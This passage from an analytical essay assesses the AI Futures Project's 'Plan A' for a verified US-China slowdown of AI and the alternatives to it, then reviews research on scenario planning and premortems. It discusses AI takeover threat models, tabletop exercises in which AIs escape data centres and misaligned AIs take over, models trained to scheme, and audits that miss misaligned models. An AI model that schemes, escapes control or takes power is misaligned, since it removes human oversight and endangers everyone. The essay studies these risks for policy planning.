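The chips that inspectors never found are another reason to hurry. The paper assumes that China has hidden as many as it can and is using them to build the most dangerous AI it can. By its calculation, such a project would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. In the paper's example, the project has the equivalent of 500,000 H100 chips, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses about half of them for AI research.

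In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) estimates that having a tenth of the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. The hidden project has a two-hundredth of the computing power that the rest of the world uses for research. If every tenfold reduction slowed progress by the same factor, the project would be about 60 times slower, with a range of 18 to 120. It could also copy published research, which would speed it up. There is therefore good reason to think that a hidden project would be slow, but how long it would take to succeed is very uncertain.

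Chips and algorithms also improve every year. An AI that now takes an enormous data centre to train might eventually need only a university's computers, and no inspector could find all of those. Alexander adds that during a delay people would still face nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might help with. He thinks this last consideration allows a slightly longer delay than the others, but still decades, not centuries.

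### What has to be true

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* acknowledges that a story tends to blur what its writers predict with what they recommend. This is partly why they wrote a supplement called "Plan A Assumptions". Not everything in the story matters to the plan. In 2037, for example, the world has reliable lie detectors, but one of the writers said that this part was not particularly important to the plan. The plan depends much more on the assumptions below.

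| What has to be true | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| American leaders propose the deal in time and keep supporting it | The race continues or starts again |
| China's leaders prefer a tie to a race they are losing | The United States has to slow down alone or keep racing |
| Inspectors can find nearly all the chips and see what they are doing | A secret project may reach superintelligence first |
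| Dangerous AI continues to need a huge number of chips | Inspecting data centres no longer prevents anyone from building it |
| Both countries can come to agree on whether thieves could steal the models | Development stays paused |
| People can control AIs as capable as the best humans | The countries have to pause at a lower level |
| Those AIs help to solve alignment within a few years | The pause has to last longer |

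The last three assumptions can turn out false without ruining the plan, provided people notice. Larsen says the countries could remain paused until they were confident about theft, so the date of January 2030 doesn't matter much. But each delay gives the deal more time to fail, so the plan can survive only a limited number of them. The plan would also fail if people wrongly believed they had the AIs under control. One reader found it hard to believe that humans would still have any choice about handing over power after a decade alongside millions of human-level AIs.

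The most obvious piece of luck is American wisdom. The story's one liberty is that America is "wise and foresightful by narrative fiat", in Alexander's words. Everyone else has to behave believably, and other countries try to thwart America whenever it is in their interest. An American president could choose to propose the deal, but almost everyone else can only try to persuade the president or hope it happens.

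Friedman argues that a scenario cannot stress-test a policy if the writers simply stipulate the political transformation that the policy depends on. That is too strict in one respect, because any recommendation has to assume that somebody follows it. But the scenario depends on much more than a single good decision. A deal that starts in 2029 has to last through three presidential terms to reach 2040, and each new president could abandon it. Some Astral Codex Ten readers also called the premise a fantasy. One pointed out that only Nixon could have opened relations with China, and asked who could put this deal together.

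Another reader, who admired the level of detail, thought the authors had overlooked what American politicians would want. Both presidential candidates in the story try out increasingly dramatic ideas about AI. If voters dislike the AI companies that much, the simplest promise is a government takeover, which existing laws might allow, but the reader complained that the story leaves this possibility out. The question about equilibrium ought to reveal this sort of gap. The authors may have missed it because they had already decided that America would make the right choices.

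China's behaviour is easier to believe, though critics doubt that too. One reader complained that the paper conflates China's interests with those of its leaders, who might not welcome a deal that made ordinary citizens rich and reduced their own power. Someone replied that the leaders would be in more danger if America won the race, since they could lose everything. The paper similarly predicts that China will realise how bad its position is as American AI improves.

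The terms favour China. According to Tom Davidson's figures in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the American share of the world's AI computing power falls from 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. An American advantage of ten to one therefore shrinks to less than two to one, and publishing all the research removes the American lead in algorithms as well. These terms make it much more plausible that China would sign, but they also make the deal harder for an American president to defend.

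### A long chain of disputed assumptions

Séb Krier, who has worked for the UK government, compares Plan A to a highly leveraged bet. He thinks it stacks one disputed assumption on another, including explosive economic growth and robots that can replace almost all human labour, and recommends very disruptive policies on that basis. He would rather let societies muddle through by trial and error, with special precautions for a few dangers such as engineered diseases.

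*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* agrees that events will never happen exactly as the plan describes. It says that the Normandy landings didn't go exactly to plan either, but nobody could have coordinated the invasion without one. It also argues that Plan A leaves more room for trial and error. Without a deal, companies would have a few months at most to try out alignment strategies before they had to trust their AIs, whereas Plan A gives them about ten more years.

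The authors are right that a policy can work even when the story about it turns out wrong in most of its details. Inspecting data centres would still make sense if the growth figures were far too high. Krier's objection is stronger against the first four assumptions in the table, because any version of the deal needs all of them. But muddling through also assumes that people will survive their mistakes and be able to correct them. Krier and the authors disagree more about that than about planning.

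One of Alexander's readers observed that it is also unclear what Plan A would recommend if AI progressed more slowly. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz thinks people should seriously consider the plan and its details, but he does not endorse it or suggest that anyone enact it as written.

### Officials who explain the evidence away

In the LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one critic replied with a different story. India's leading AI company publishes a paper about some training data that makes its model more pleasant to use. Academics notice that the model also seems cleverer, though the standard tests don't show it, and that the paper leaves out too much for anyone to reproduce the work fully. They write to the American regulator, which has 200 staff and is also dealing with complaints about biased European models and an ocean data centre that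 is harming fish. By the time the regulator makes any progress with India, two American companies have probably copied the technique.

Nothing terrible has happened, so nobody wants a diplomatic fight. A month later, some tests suggest models trained this way may be more inclined to scheme. After another month the regulator reaches the president, who has to speak at a conference about fish and would have to threaten other leaders over a technical score. The critic concludes that governments could not slow algorithmic progress more than twofold this way, and that the countries most willing to bend the rules would gain an advantage.

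The critic's story applies scenario scrutiny to its inventors' own proposal and finds a real weakness. The authors generally answer doubts about regulators by saying that the evidence would be public, so anyone could check a decision to ban a technique. But in the critic's story, outsiders see the evidence and raise the alarm, and officials still find reasons to wait. The weakness matters more because Romeo Dean, one of the authors, conceded on a podcast that the slowdown in algorithms has to come mainly from regulation, and that transparency alone would not be enough.

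Leaders might also hesitate to impose the plan's main penalty. Nuclear deterrence works, Forethought's Davidson notes, because a country that attacks expects retaliation. Under Plan A, if the United States cheated, China would have to destroy American data centres knowing that it would then lose its own. Both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. The cheater might already have copied its new models somewhere safe. A few days of indecision could be fatal, so Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AIs carry out the penalty without human approval, but people would have to trust those AIs before they had finished solving alignment.

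*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the countries have no agreed way to settle a dispute before they start destroying things, and asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better structure, but thought even this loose arrangement would be a significant improvement on no deal. That may be true, but the critic has identified another task that somebody could start now, which is to design penalties much smaller than wrecking the world economy.

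### Breakthroughs that need few chips

Plan A restricts what people can do with large numbers of chips but requires them to publish their ideas. One reader thought this was backwards, because researchers might well discover a learning algorithm efficient enough to produce a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and publishing the algorithm would give it to everyone. The reader wanted governments to limit advanced research to people with security clearances and to punish anyone who passed it on.

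Defenders of the plan replied that it does try to slow algorithmic progress, by steering companies towards larger training runs instead. One defender estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of computing power, which would make such a discovery by a small laboratory unlikely. One author worried that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the dangers of AI, but was open to stricter rules if there were political will for them and a way to reduce their harms.

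Another participant asked what would happen next. If Chinese and American officials supervised each other's secret research, both governments would learn of the breakthrough, and each could use it without the other knowing. The reader admitted this would still be very bad news, and put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95%. So secrecy might delay the discovery but would not keep the deal stable afterwards.

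Neither side has a good answer for a world in which dangerous AI needs few chips. The continuing need for many chips is therefore a large piece of luck, perhaps the largest after American wisdom. Negotiators can't directly change it, but they can watch for trouble by measuring how much less computing it takes each year to match an existing model. MIRI's governance team thought the amount needed might fall as fast as 60-fold a year, and Plan A would have to slow that decline drastically.

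### Dismantling chip production

Plan A lets the number of chips keep growing while it holds back progress in algorithms. Davidson compares the extra chips to dry tinder. Total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and he assumes each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year without the extra chips would take about two weeks. In 2040 it would take less than a day. A country that feared this would be tempted to cheat first.

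How much this matters depends on how bad things would be without the plan. If an ordinary intelligence explosion were 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one could hardly be worse. If the risk were 10%, the extra chips could make the plan more dangerous than doing nothing. Davidson leans towards limiting chips first and letting algorithms improve slowly, because governments could add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy them. But better algorithms may produce AIs whose reasoning people can't read. Larsen thinks someone should write a version of Plan A along these lines, and says it would probably be easier to enforce.

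The critic who told the story about India would go further. Governments would destroy many of the existing chips, the factories, and the machines that print the most advanced chips, and would disperse the teams that know how to build them. If the deal then failed, the critic expects countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading AIs again, which would give them time to negotiate another deal. Officials would also find it easier to control physical objects than to judge the latest training technique.

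One of the authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, and called it a variant of an indefinite halt. The author worried most about a secret project with 100,000 chips, which would matter little in Plan A but might give a country a decisive advantage in a world that had given up most of its computing. The critic put the chance that spies would discover the project above 70%, and believed that most of its chips would break after about five years. Another participant answered that each country could still gain power by secretly building a stronger AI, however dangerous both believed it to be.

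Much depends on how quickly a country could rebuild. One reader pointed to China, which has been trying since about 2019 to make its own machines for printing the most advanced chips. According to a Reuters report the reader quoted, former engineers from ASML, the Dutch company that makes these machines, completed a prototype in China in 2025, and the government wants it to produce working chips by 2028. China would then have taken about nine years, with experienced engineers and a foreign industry to copy, so the critic's estimate of 10 to 20 years is plausible. A government that had secretly kept a few machines and the people who ran them could do it much faster.

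## Planning for different amounts of political will

Plan A and the proposal to dismantle chip production both depend on rival governments making enormous sacrifices. A safety researcher at an AI company can't do much with either if the president has no interest in a deal. The AI Futures Project therefore sketched four other ways the United States might respond to superintelligence, or fail to respond. The five plans cover a range of political will, from governments that would stop AI development altogether to companies that will barely slow down. For most people, which of these situations they end up in is largely a matter of luck, but they can decide beforehand what they would do in each.

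### The alternatives to Plan A

The stories branch in 2029, when a new American president has to decide what to do about AI. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says the D in Plan D stands for "do nothing" or "default". Under this plan, American companies race each other and China, and let AIs do more and more of the research. Hamamoto (2026) writes in *What Is AI 2040?* that the companies spend at least 1% of their resources on safety, and that the authors call anything less Plan E. AI automates programming in early 2030, and superintelligence arrives about a year later. The authors consider Plan D atrocious. Most of them expect the companies to lose control of their AIs. They also fear that a president or chief executive with obedient AIs would become a dictator, or that other countries would go to war to avoid being dominated.

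Under Plan C, the leading American company uses part of its lead to work on safety. It reluctantly pauses just before AI fully automates its research, but its rivals catch up. The companies then tell the president that they can devote 20% of their computing to safety and still stay ahead of China, so the race resumes. The authors think this is better than Plan D but still bad, because a few months is too short and the safety teams would be too small and too optimistic about their own work. In a stronger version, C+, American law requires a delay of at least two months.

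Plan B is to sabotage China's AI programme and use the extra time for safety work. The president merges the main American AI projects into one, and the two countries move from cyberattacks to physical sabotage. By 2031 the president has to choose between handing control to the AIs and risking a war. Plan B might buy more time than Plan C, but the authors worry that a government could easily carry out the sabotage but skip the safety work.

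Plan S is an indefinite halt, close to what MIRI wants. Inspectors track most of the chips, and governments ban research into better algorithms while people go on using existing AIs. Secret projects continue, but AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning and progress is at least ten times slower. The authors think Plan S might be better than Plan A, partly because it is simpler and harder for inexpert regulators to botch. They still prefer Plan A because they expect even a well-run halt to collapse within a decade or so, by which time people would have learned less about alignment than under Plan A. Kokotajlo adds that a country that has stopped completely can't stay ahead of a secret project. He might switch to Plan S if he were convinced that countries could keep such a deal for decades.

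In the stories for Plans B, C and D, the United States and China negotiate, but the talks fail because the United States won't let China check its compliance. A president who wanted Plan A could therefore end up with Plan C. Inspection methods that protect commercial and military secrets would make that less likely.

### Time, risk and probability

Eli Lifland, one of the authors, estimated what would happen if the United States attempted each plan from early 2029. Five of the authors also estimated how likely each plan is. The table gives these figures as Hamamoto reports them. "Time" means the time between AI that automates programming and AI that could take over the world.

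| Plan | Time | Risk of AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 6 years | 28% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: American regulation | 1.5 years | 55% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: a company spends its lead | 1.1 years | 60% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: full race | 1 year | 75% | 10% | 25–50% |

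There are no such figures for Plan S, which is counted among the other possibilities. Lifland was confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D, but not at all confident in his precise numbers.

The summary of 80,000 Hours' interview gives Plan A "or something like it" a higher chance, 5–20%. This broader description may explain the difference. The range for Plan D is second-hand, but all five authors considered it the most likely plan. Larsen put it at 50%, while the others put it between 25% and 30%. In the interview, Kokotajlo also thought it unlikely that governments would make a major deal with China or force companies to go much slower than full speed.

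Plan C takes only about five weeks longer than Plan D, yet Lifland's estimate of the takeover risk is 15 points lower under Plan C. Five weeks of extra research probably can't account for the whole difference. A company that is willing to give up part of its lead is likely to be more careful in other ways too, so forcing a careless company to wait five weeks might reduce the risk much less.

The plans also differ in how much safety work people could do. Lifland expects about 200 researcher-years under Plan D and a million under Plan A. Plan A would still be dangerous. Hamamoto reports that the authors' own estimates of its takeover risk range from 19% to 30%. In the interview, Kokotajlo compared the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone and put the risk of total catastrophe at about 15%.

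### Adding up the risk

The overall risk is each plan's probability multiplied by the risk if that plan happens, summed across the plans. The probabilities below are invented but fall within the authors' ranges. They leave out Plan S and everything else so that they add up to 100%.

| Plan | Assumed probability | Contribution to takeover risk | Contribution to chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|
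| A | 10% | 2.8 points | 4.2 points |
| B | 15% | 7.5 points | 3.8 points |
| C+ | 20% | 11.0 points | 5.0 points |
| C | 15% | 9.0 points | 3.0 points |
| D | 40% | 30.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Total | 100% | 60.3% | 20.0% |

Plan D accounts for half of the takeover risk. Plan A is only a quarter as likely as Plan D but contributes slightly more to the chance of a great future.

Campaigners and diplomats could reduce the total risk by making a better plan more likely. If they moved 5 points of probability from Plan D to Plan A, the total would fall by 5% × (75% − 28%), or about 2.4 points. Researchers could instead make Plan D less dangerous. To achieve the same reduction, they would have to lower the risk under Plan D from 75% to about 69%. A smaller improvement in political will, which moved the same 5 points only from Plan D to Plan C, would reduce the total by just 0.75 points.

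Whether it is better to make Plan A more likely or Plan D safer depends heavily on how dangerous Plan D is. Kokotajlo puts the takeover risk under Plan D at 90%, and his co-author Greenblatt puts it at 45%. They give Plan D similar probabilities, 30% and 28%. If both put the risk under Plan A at 25%, moving one percentage point of probability from D to A would reduce the overall takeover risk by 0.65 points on Kokotajlo's estimates and 0.20 on Greenblatt's. Cutting the risk under D by one point would reduce it by 0.30 and 0.28. So if the two kinds of work were equally hard, Kokotajlo's estimates would favour political work and Greenblatt's would favour safety work at an AI company. They aren't equally hard, and nobody has a good estimate of how much effort either takes.

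People who work on what happens after humanity avoids a takeover need a slightly different calculation. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* argues that they have to consider both how much they could improve the future and how likely humanity is to avoid a takeover. It applies this to different arrival dates for AI, but the reasoning also works for levels of political will. Suppose a safeguard against dictatorship made a great future 10 percentage points more likely in any world without an AI takeover. It would add 7.2 points under Plan A and only 2.5 under Plan D. But Plan D is four times as likely in the example, so the safeguard would do slightly more good there overall (1.0 points against 0.7).

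### When political will changes

Political will can change quickly. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that people in Washington know what is politically feasible now but are bad at predicting what will be feasible after a few more years of AI progress. His group has run about 100 tabletop exercises. In many of them, the players in charge of governments let the AI race get out of control and then abruptly tried to shut everything down, usually too late. They often did so after an incident such as an AI escaping from a data centre.

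Political will can also run out. About ten of the exercises began with the United States and China already interested in something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. But in one of them, governments restricted computing without making companies publish their research. Few people could work with the AIs, so alignment research made little progress. A new administration then lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo thinks something like this happened roughly twice. The exercises can't show how likely a takeover is, because one of the players decides whether the AIs are aligned. They are better evidence about how people behave under pressure, though the players know that nobody will really die.

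Political will may arrive late or disappear early, so measures that help at several levels of it are especially useful. Kokotajlo now wishes that Plan A had started with American regulation and only then invited China to match it. China would catch up slightly, but it would also have more reason to believe that the Americans were serious. He expects the regulation to slow China too, because much of its progress builds on American progress.

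In August his group suggested tentative rules, which Hamamoto summarises. Companies might have to reserve about 70% of their computing for outside customers and 25% for safety work they carry out openly. Another rule would let them automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. In the example above, moving 5 percentage points of probability from Plan D to C+ would reduce the overall risk by 1 percentage point. If half of those cases then led to Plan A, the reduction would be about 1.7 percentage points.

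Other measures help at one level and do harm at another. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) contrasts control with distribution. Governments could restrict access to the best models and to research about them, which might keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. But this could make it easier for a small group to seize power, and the remedy is to spread AI widely and develop it more openly. The problem is extreme in Plan B, where one president controls the project that is supposed to keep everyone safe.

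### Plans for a single company

An AI company can't impose Plan A, but it needs to know what to do if governments never reach an agreement. In *The Checklist*, Sam Bowman (2024), who led a safety research group at Anthropic, described what his company or a similar one would have to accomplish. He expected AI to be able to do any remote job by the end of the decade, in a world not wildly different from that of 2024.

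Bowman divided the work into three periods. In the first, before AI reached roughly human level, the company would stay close to the frontier, prepare its safety methods and build safeguards that could stop a model from doing serious harm even if it tried. In the second, it would use AIs of roughly human level to help solve alignment for more capable ones. In the third, its models would be broadly superhuman. He thought the company would already have made its most important decisions by then, so he left that part of the checklist empty. He hoped that institutions with democratic legitimacy would make the remaining decisions.

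Bowman also considered what would happen if other companies cared less. He wanted Anthropic's safety policy to pass what he called the LeCun Test, after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who doubts that AI poses such dangers. Another company should be able to adopt the policy, put someone who thinks the concerns are mostly nonsense in charge of it, and still either behave safely or fail visibly. He thought it would be hard to pass this test without trusted outside organisations to judge whether a system was safe. Anthropic couldn't set these up itself because of the conflict of interest, so its plan relied on others having the political will to do it.

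One commenter objected that Bowman had no clear exit plan, and that handing the decisions to the government wasn't enough because officials might turn to people like Bowman for a plan. The commenter wanted the company to build AIs about as capable as the best human experts and trustworthy enough to take over the research, and then to have more than three years before competition forced it to build anything much more capable. The commenter also wanted it to be able to withstand the most determined state hackers as soon as AI sped up AI research more than fivefold, which was earlier than Bowman seemed to require. A company can work on its security by itself, but to get the three years it needs a very large lead or an agreement with its rivals.

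Joshua Clymer's *Planning for extreme AI risks* (2025) is more explicit about how a company's plan might end. His imaginary developer, also called Magma like Karnofsky's, is within a few months of the frontier and cares only about preventing a takeover by AI or people. It might safely automate its research, so that its human researchers can retire. It might join its rivals in a pause of more than about four months, which Clymer prefers if it is possible. Or it might slow down alone and let others overtake it, which would free resources for safety and make its warnings more credible.

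Until AI speeds up the software side of AI research about threefold, Clymer recommends that Magma develop AI as fast as it can and not let safety work slow it by more than about 5%. He thinks AIs below that level are probably too weak to cause an extreme catastrophe, and that other companies wouldn't slow down if Magma did. Stronger AIs would help with safety research and give Magma more influence. Meanwhile, Magma should spend most of its safety budget on preparation, especially warning people, learning to get useful safety research out of AIs, and improving security. After the threefold speed-up, its strategy should depend mainly on how willing other developers are to cooperate.

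This is a reasonable answer to very low political will, but it could also help keep political will low. A company that races until the last moment gives its rivals a reason to race too, as Clymer acknowledges. The company also has to notice when AI has sped up its research threefold, and then act against its commercial interests just as its models become most valuable. Clymer doesn't present the plan as one that outsiders could enforce, so they would have to trust the company to change course.

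Anthropic's later "bumpers" approach is meant for a company that still doesn't fully understand alignment when it builds powerful AI. The company audits a model in many ways, and if it finds signs of misalignment, it rewinds part of the training and tries again. If the same problem keeps coming back, it changes its plans. How safe this is depends on the audits. If 80% of attempts produced a misaligned model and the audits missed a tenth of those, about 29% of the models that passed would still be misaligned, even if every aligned model passed. That would be much better than 80%, but a company in a race might treat a pass as proof of safety.

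### Which worlds to plan for

People can't prepare equally for every level of political will, and they disagree about whether to concentrate on the likely ones. Yudkowsky warned in 2022 against convenient assumptions that lead people to plan for a world that is easier to save than the real one. As they assume away more unpleasant facts, the world they are planning for becomes very unlikely to exist. He thinks that even if there were a good argument for betting everything on an improbable assumption, a person could make that bet only once, and that people who reason this way rarely keep count of their assumptions.

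Jeffrey Ladish gave contrary advice the same year, which was to play to your outs. In his view, people should work on the futures where their effort could still make the difference, even unlikely ones, like a card player who counts on drawing the one card that could still win.

Ladish is right that the most likely world isn't always the best one to prepare for. If Plan A has a 10% chance, preparation that raises the chance of success under it by 10 percentage points adds 1 point to the overall chance of success. A project that raises the chance of success by 1 point under Plan D, which has a 40% chance in the example, adds only 0.4. But if the Plan A preparation helps only when China also admits inspectors and engineers finish their equipment in time, and each of these has an even chance, it adds 0.25 points. Yudkowsky's warning applies here because these two extra conditions make the work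 on Plan D the better choice.

Unlike card players, AI planners don't know all the possible outcomes, and they can lose something by ignoring those that look hopeless. Lifland estimates a 25% chance of avoiding a takeover even under Plan D, and a gamble on a better plan could reduce that chance. Ladish's advice is therefore safest when the preparation does little harm if the hoped-for conditions never arise. Chip tracking is a good example, since governments would need it for Plan A or Plan S and could use it to find secret projects even without a deal. Clymer's advice to develop AI as fast as possible is much riskier, because if the company never slows down and no pause follows, it will only have made Plan D happen sooner.

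## Whether detailed stories improve or distort judgement

Each condition that a plan depends on makes the plan less likely to work, but it can also make a story about the plan more convincing, because it helps explain how one event leads to the next. A reader of a detailed account of how the United States and China agree to slow AI down may therefore learn a lot about what a deal would require, but also become too confident that it will happen.

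### The arithmetic of a story

If a story has ten steps and each is 85% likely, it has only a 20% chance of happening as told (0.85¹⁰). By contrast, five independent routes to a good outcome, each with a 10% chance, give a 41% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.9⁵). Readers will probably find the ten-step story more convincing than any one of the five routes, even though the five together are twice as likely to succeed.

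Both calculations assume independence, and shared causes can make the first estimate too low and the second too high. Suppose there is an even chance that the government is competent, and each step is 97% likely if the government is competent and 73% likely if it isn't. The average is still 85%, but the whole story now has a 39% chance, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Now suppose that all five alternative routes need political will, which has a one-in-five chance of appearing, and that each route then works half the time. Each still has a 10% chance, but the chance that at least one works falls from 41% to 19%. Planners can allow for this by estimating each step as if the earlier ones had already happened, and by looking for alternatives that don't all depend on the same condition.

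A plan can also succeed if events don't follow the story exactly. If people could find a substitute for a failed step half the time, the ten-step plan would have a 46% chance of success instead of 20%. A critic could also easily abuse the calculation by splitting each step in two and giving each half the same 85% chance, which would lower the answer to 4% without any new information about the world.

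### Why detail makes events seem likelier

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would completely suspend relations that year. The average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, because relations are suspended in every future where both happen.

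Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found the same pattern among 245 students. The students gave a 2.2% chance to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, but a 3.1% chance to an earthquake in California that caused such a flood.

The forecasters' answers were inconsistent, but the experiment doesn't show which answer was worse. The mention of Poland may have corrected an oversight by reminding people of a real danger that the others had missed. Or perhaps people judged how naturally an invasion would lead to a diplomatic break and forgot to consider how likely the invasion was. Tversky and Kahneman favoured the second explanation. They thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome was feasible, but could be highly misleading as the main way to estimate its probability.

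Tversky and Kahneman had also described the simulation heuristic, the habit of judging how likely an event is by how easily we can imagine it. People who spend months writing about a treaty will find it easy to imagine, whether or not it is likely. Tversky and Kahneman thought the heuristic makes a plan's success seem too likely, because success takes a series of likely steps, while failure can happen in many ways that each seem unlikely. Pessimists can make the same mistake, since a detailed story of an AI takeover is also a long series of steps.

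People make fewer of these errors when they consider the parts separately. In another experiment, 65% of students said that men over 55 who had had a heart attack outnumbered all men who had had one. Among students who first estimated how many of the men were over 55, 31% made this error. A planner could similarly estimate the chance of each step before estimating the chance of the whole story.

Another problem with success stories is that their writers begin by assuming success. Koehler's *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) reviewed experiments in which people explained or imagined a possibility, and concluded that doing so makes them more confident that it is true. Koehler argues that they temporarily treat it as true and ask how well it fits the evidence. While doing this, they look for different information, interpret what they find more favourably and neglect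 the alternatives. Working backwards from a good outcome helps planners find tasks, but it requires the same assumption, so it may also make them overconfident.

The effect can occur even when people know that the outcome is invented. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes a 1977 experiment in which participants read psychiatric patients' case histories and explained why a patient might later have done something they knew was hypothetical, such as contributing to the Peace Corps. They came to think the event more likely. In a later experiment, people were still more confident in a theory a week after explaining why it might be true.

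Stories also affect how long people expect work to take. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days, or 48.6 if everything went as badly as possible, and took 55.5. People making such predictions mostly imagined how they would do the work and paid little attention to how long similar work had taken before. They didn't underestimate how long other people would take. The bias disappeared when the researchers had people connect their past experience to the current task.

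Planners' optimism is a reason to ask outsiders to check the dates in a success story. Alexander estimates that inspection technology for a deal would take one or two years. That could be right, and a good check would be to compare it with how long engineers took to develop earlier inspection equipment. There is no such record for aligning a superintelligence, so planners can't correct their optimism about it this way.

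### Imagining that a plan has failed

Planners can also assume failure. In a premortem, a team leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly, and the team members write down every reason they can think of. They then take turns reading out their reasons, and the leader uses the list to strengthen the plan. The psychologist Gary Klein, who devised the method, describes a team that was developing software for planning air campaigns. During the premortem, a member who had been silent until then said that the software wouldn't run well on the laptops people used in the field. The developers turned out to know of a shortcut that they had been reluctant to mention.

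The method's best-known statistic is wrong. Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* cites a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington as showing that people become 30% better at finding the correct reasons for an outcome if they imagine that it has already happened. As Collins points out in *The premortem*, the paper found that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The paper did not assess the quality of the reasons, so it doesn't show that people got better at finding correct ones. Having more reasons is still useful if somebody then sorts the good from the bad.

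Later experiments provide better evidence. Collins describes a 2010 experiment by Veinott and colleagues in which 178 students each used one of five methods to evaluate a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. But nobody carried out the plan, so the experiment can't show which level of confidence was justified.

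Gallop and Bischoff came closer to measuring quality in 2016. They gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find risks and suggest changes, using a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. The plan came from a real project, so a panel of judges could compare the teams' lists with the surprises that had occurred. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, suggested better changes and were more likely to identify the surprises. This is the most relevant experiment for AI policy, where the worst problems may also be unexpected, but it involved at most about 25 teams.

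In timed field exercises with 52 Army cadets, teams that used premortems committed fewer fouls and took no longer to plan than teams that used the standard military method. EFCOG, an association of contractors for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years of projects at the Savannah River nuclear site and strongly recommended the technique for finding risks. But a list of the risks that teams found doesn't show which ones they would have missed without a premortem.

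### Comparing imagined success with imagined failure

Two sets of experiments have compared imagined failure with imagined success. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) showed 53 students a plan for responding to a security breach at their university. Under the plan, everyone had five days to change their email password. Some students imagined that the plan had completely failed, some imagined that it had completely succeeded, and the rest did an unrelated task. Imagining failure reduced confidence, while imagining success made no significant difference compared with the unrelated task.

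That seems to conflict with Koehler's review, but with only about 18 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Or people who read a plan may already picture it working, in which case asking them to imagine success changes little. Under either explanation, someone writing a success story may be overconfident from the beginning.

In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) tested 2,345 people who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined doing badly were less confident than those who imagined doing well, but they were also more likely to blame their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. The groups did not differ in how much they then did to improve their results.

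An AI company could make the same mistake. Its staff might blame an imagined disaster on a reckless competitor or an unexpectedly fast takeoff, and never mention their own decision to race. A premortem might therefore work better if the leader also asked what the team had done to cause the failure. For a success story, the leader could similarly ask how much of the success was luck.

The evidence on planning backwards is narrower. *Backward planning* describes experiments in which people predicted how long tasks would take. Those who planned back from the finished task predicted that they would need longer than those who planned forwards, which is an improvement because people usually allow too little time. But someone planning an essay knows what a finished essay looks like and roughly how to write one, while nobody has that knowledge about a world with safe superintelligence.

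Governments may also find it hard to hold premortems openly. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing for the Atlantic Council, warn that news of a premortem may leak to the press or Congress and reduce support for a strategy. Officials may also use the premortem to weaken the plan or delay it in a futile attempt to remove every risk. Miller and Rosenblum have therefore conducted premortems in a trusted group, without a written record.

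### The costs its supporters admit

The AI Futures Project, which recommends testing policies by writing stories in which they work, lists four costs of doing so:

- Readers can get stuck on details, because a story doesn't show which parts its writers are sure of or which parts matter to the plan. It would be awkward to write that the United States nationalises AI "with 38% probability".
- A story takes longer to read than a list of principles, which is a problem for busy officials.
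- Writers can become more confident because they have been specific, while still being confused about parts of the story that they skipped over.
- Writers and readers can become too attached to one scenario, even though the best guess about the future may still be unlikely.

The group considers the last of these perhaps the biggest risk. It recommends footnotes and supplements, a short list of the main ideas, outside reviewers, and policies that would also work in many other futures. These precautions are sensible, but footnotes may not undo the effect of a vivid story. The group also says that writing scenarios reduces confusion more than abstract argument does. That is plausible, but it offers examples instead of a test.

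Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, adds that fiction writers need to entertain their audience, and there is no reason to expect the most entertaining future to be a good guide to the real one. Policy writers have a milder version of this incentive if they want busy people to finish reading. A plan that succeeds through years of routine inspections may make a worse story than one with a crisis and a summit.

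### Considering several futures

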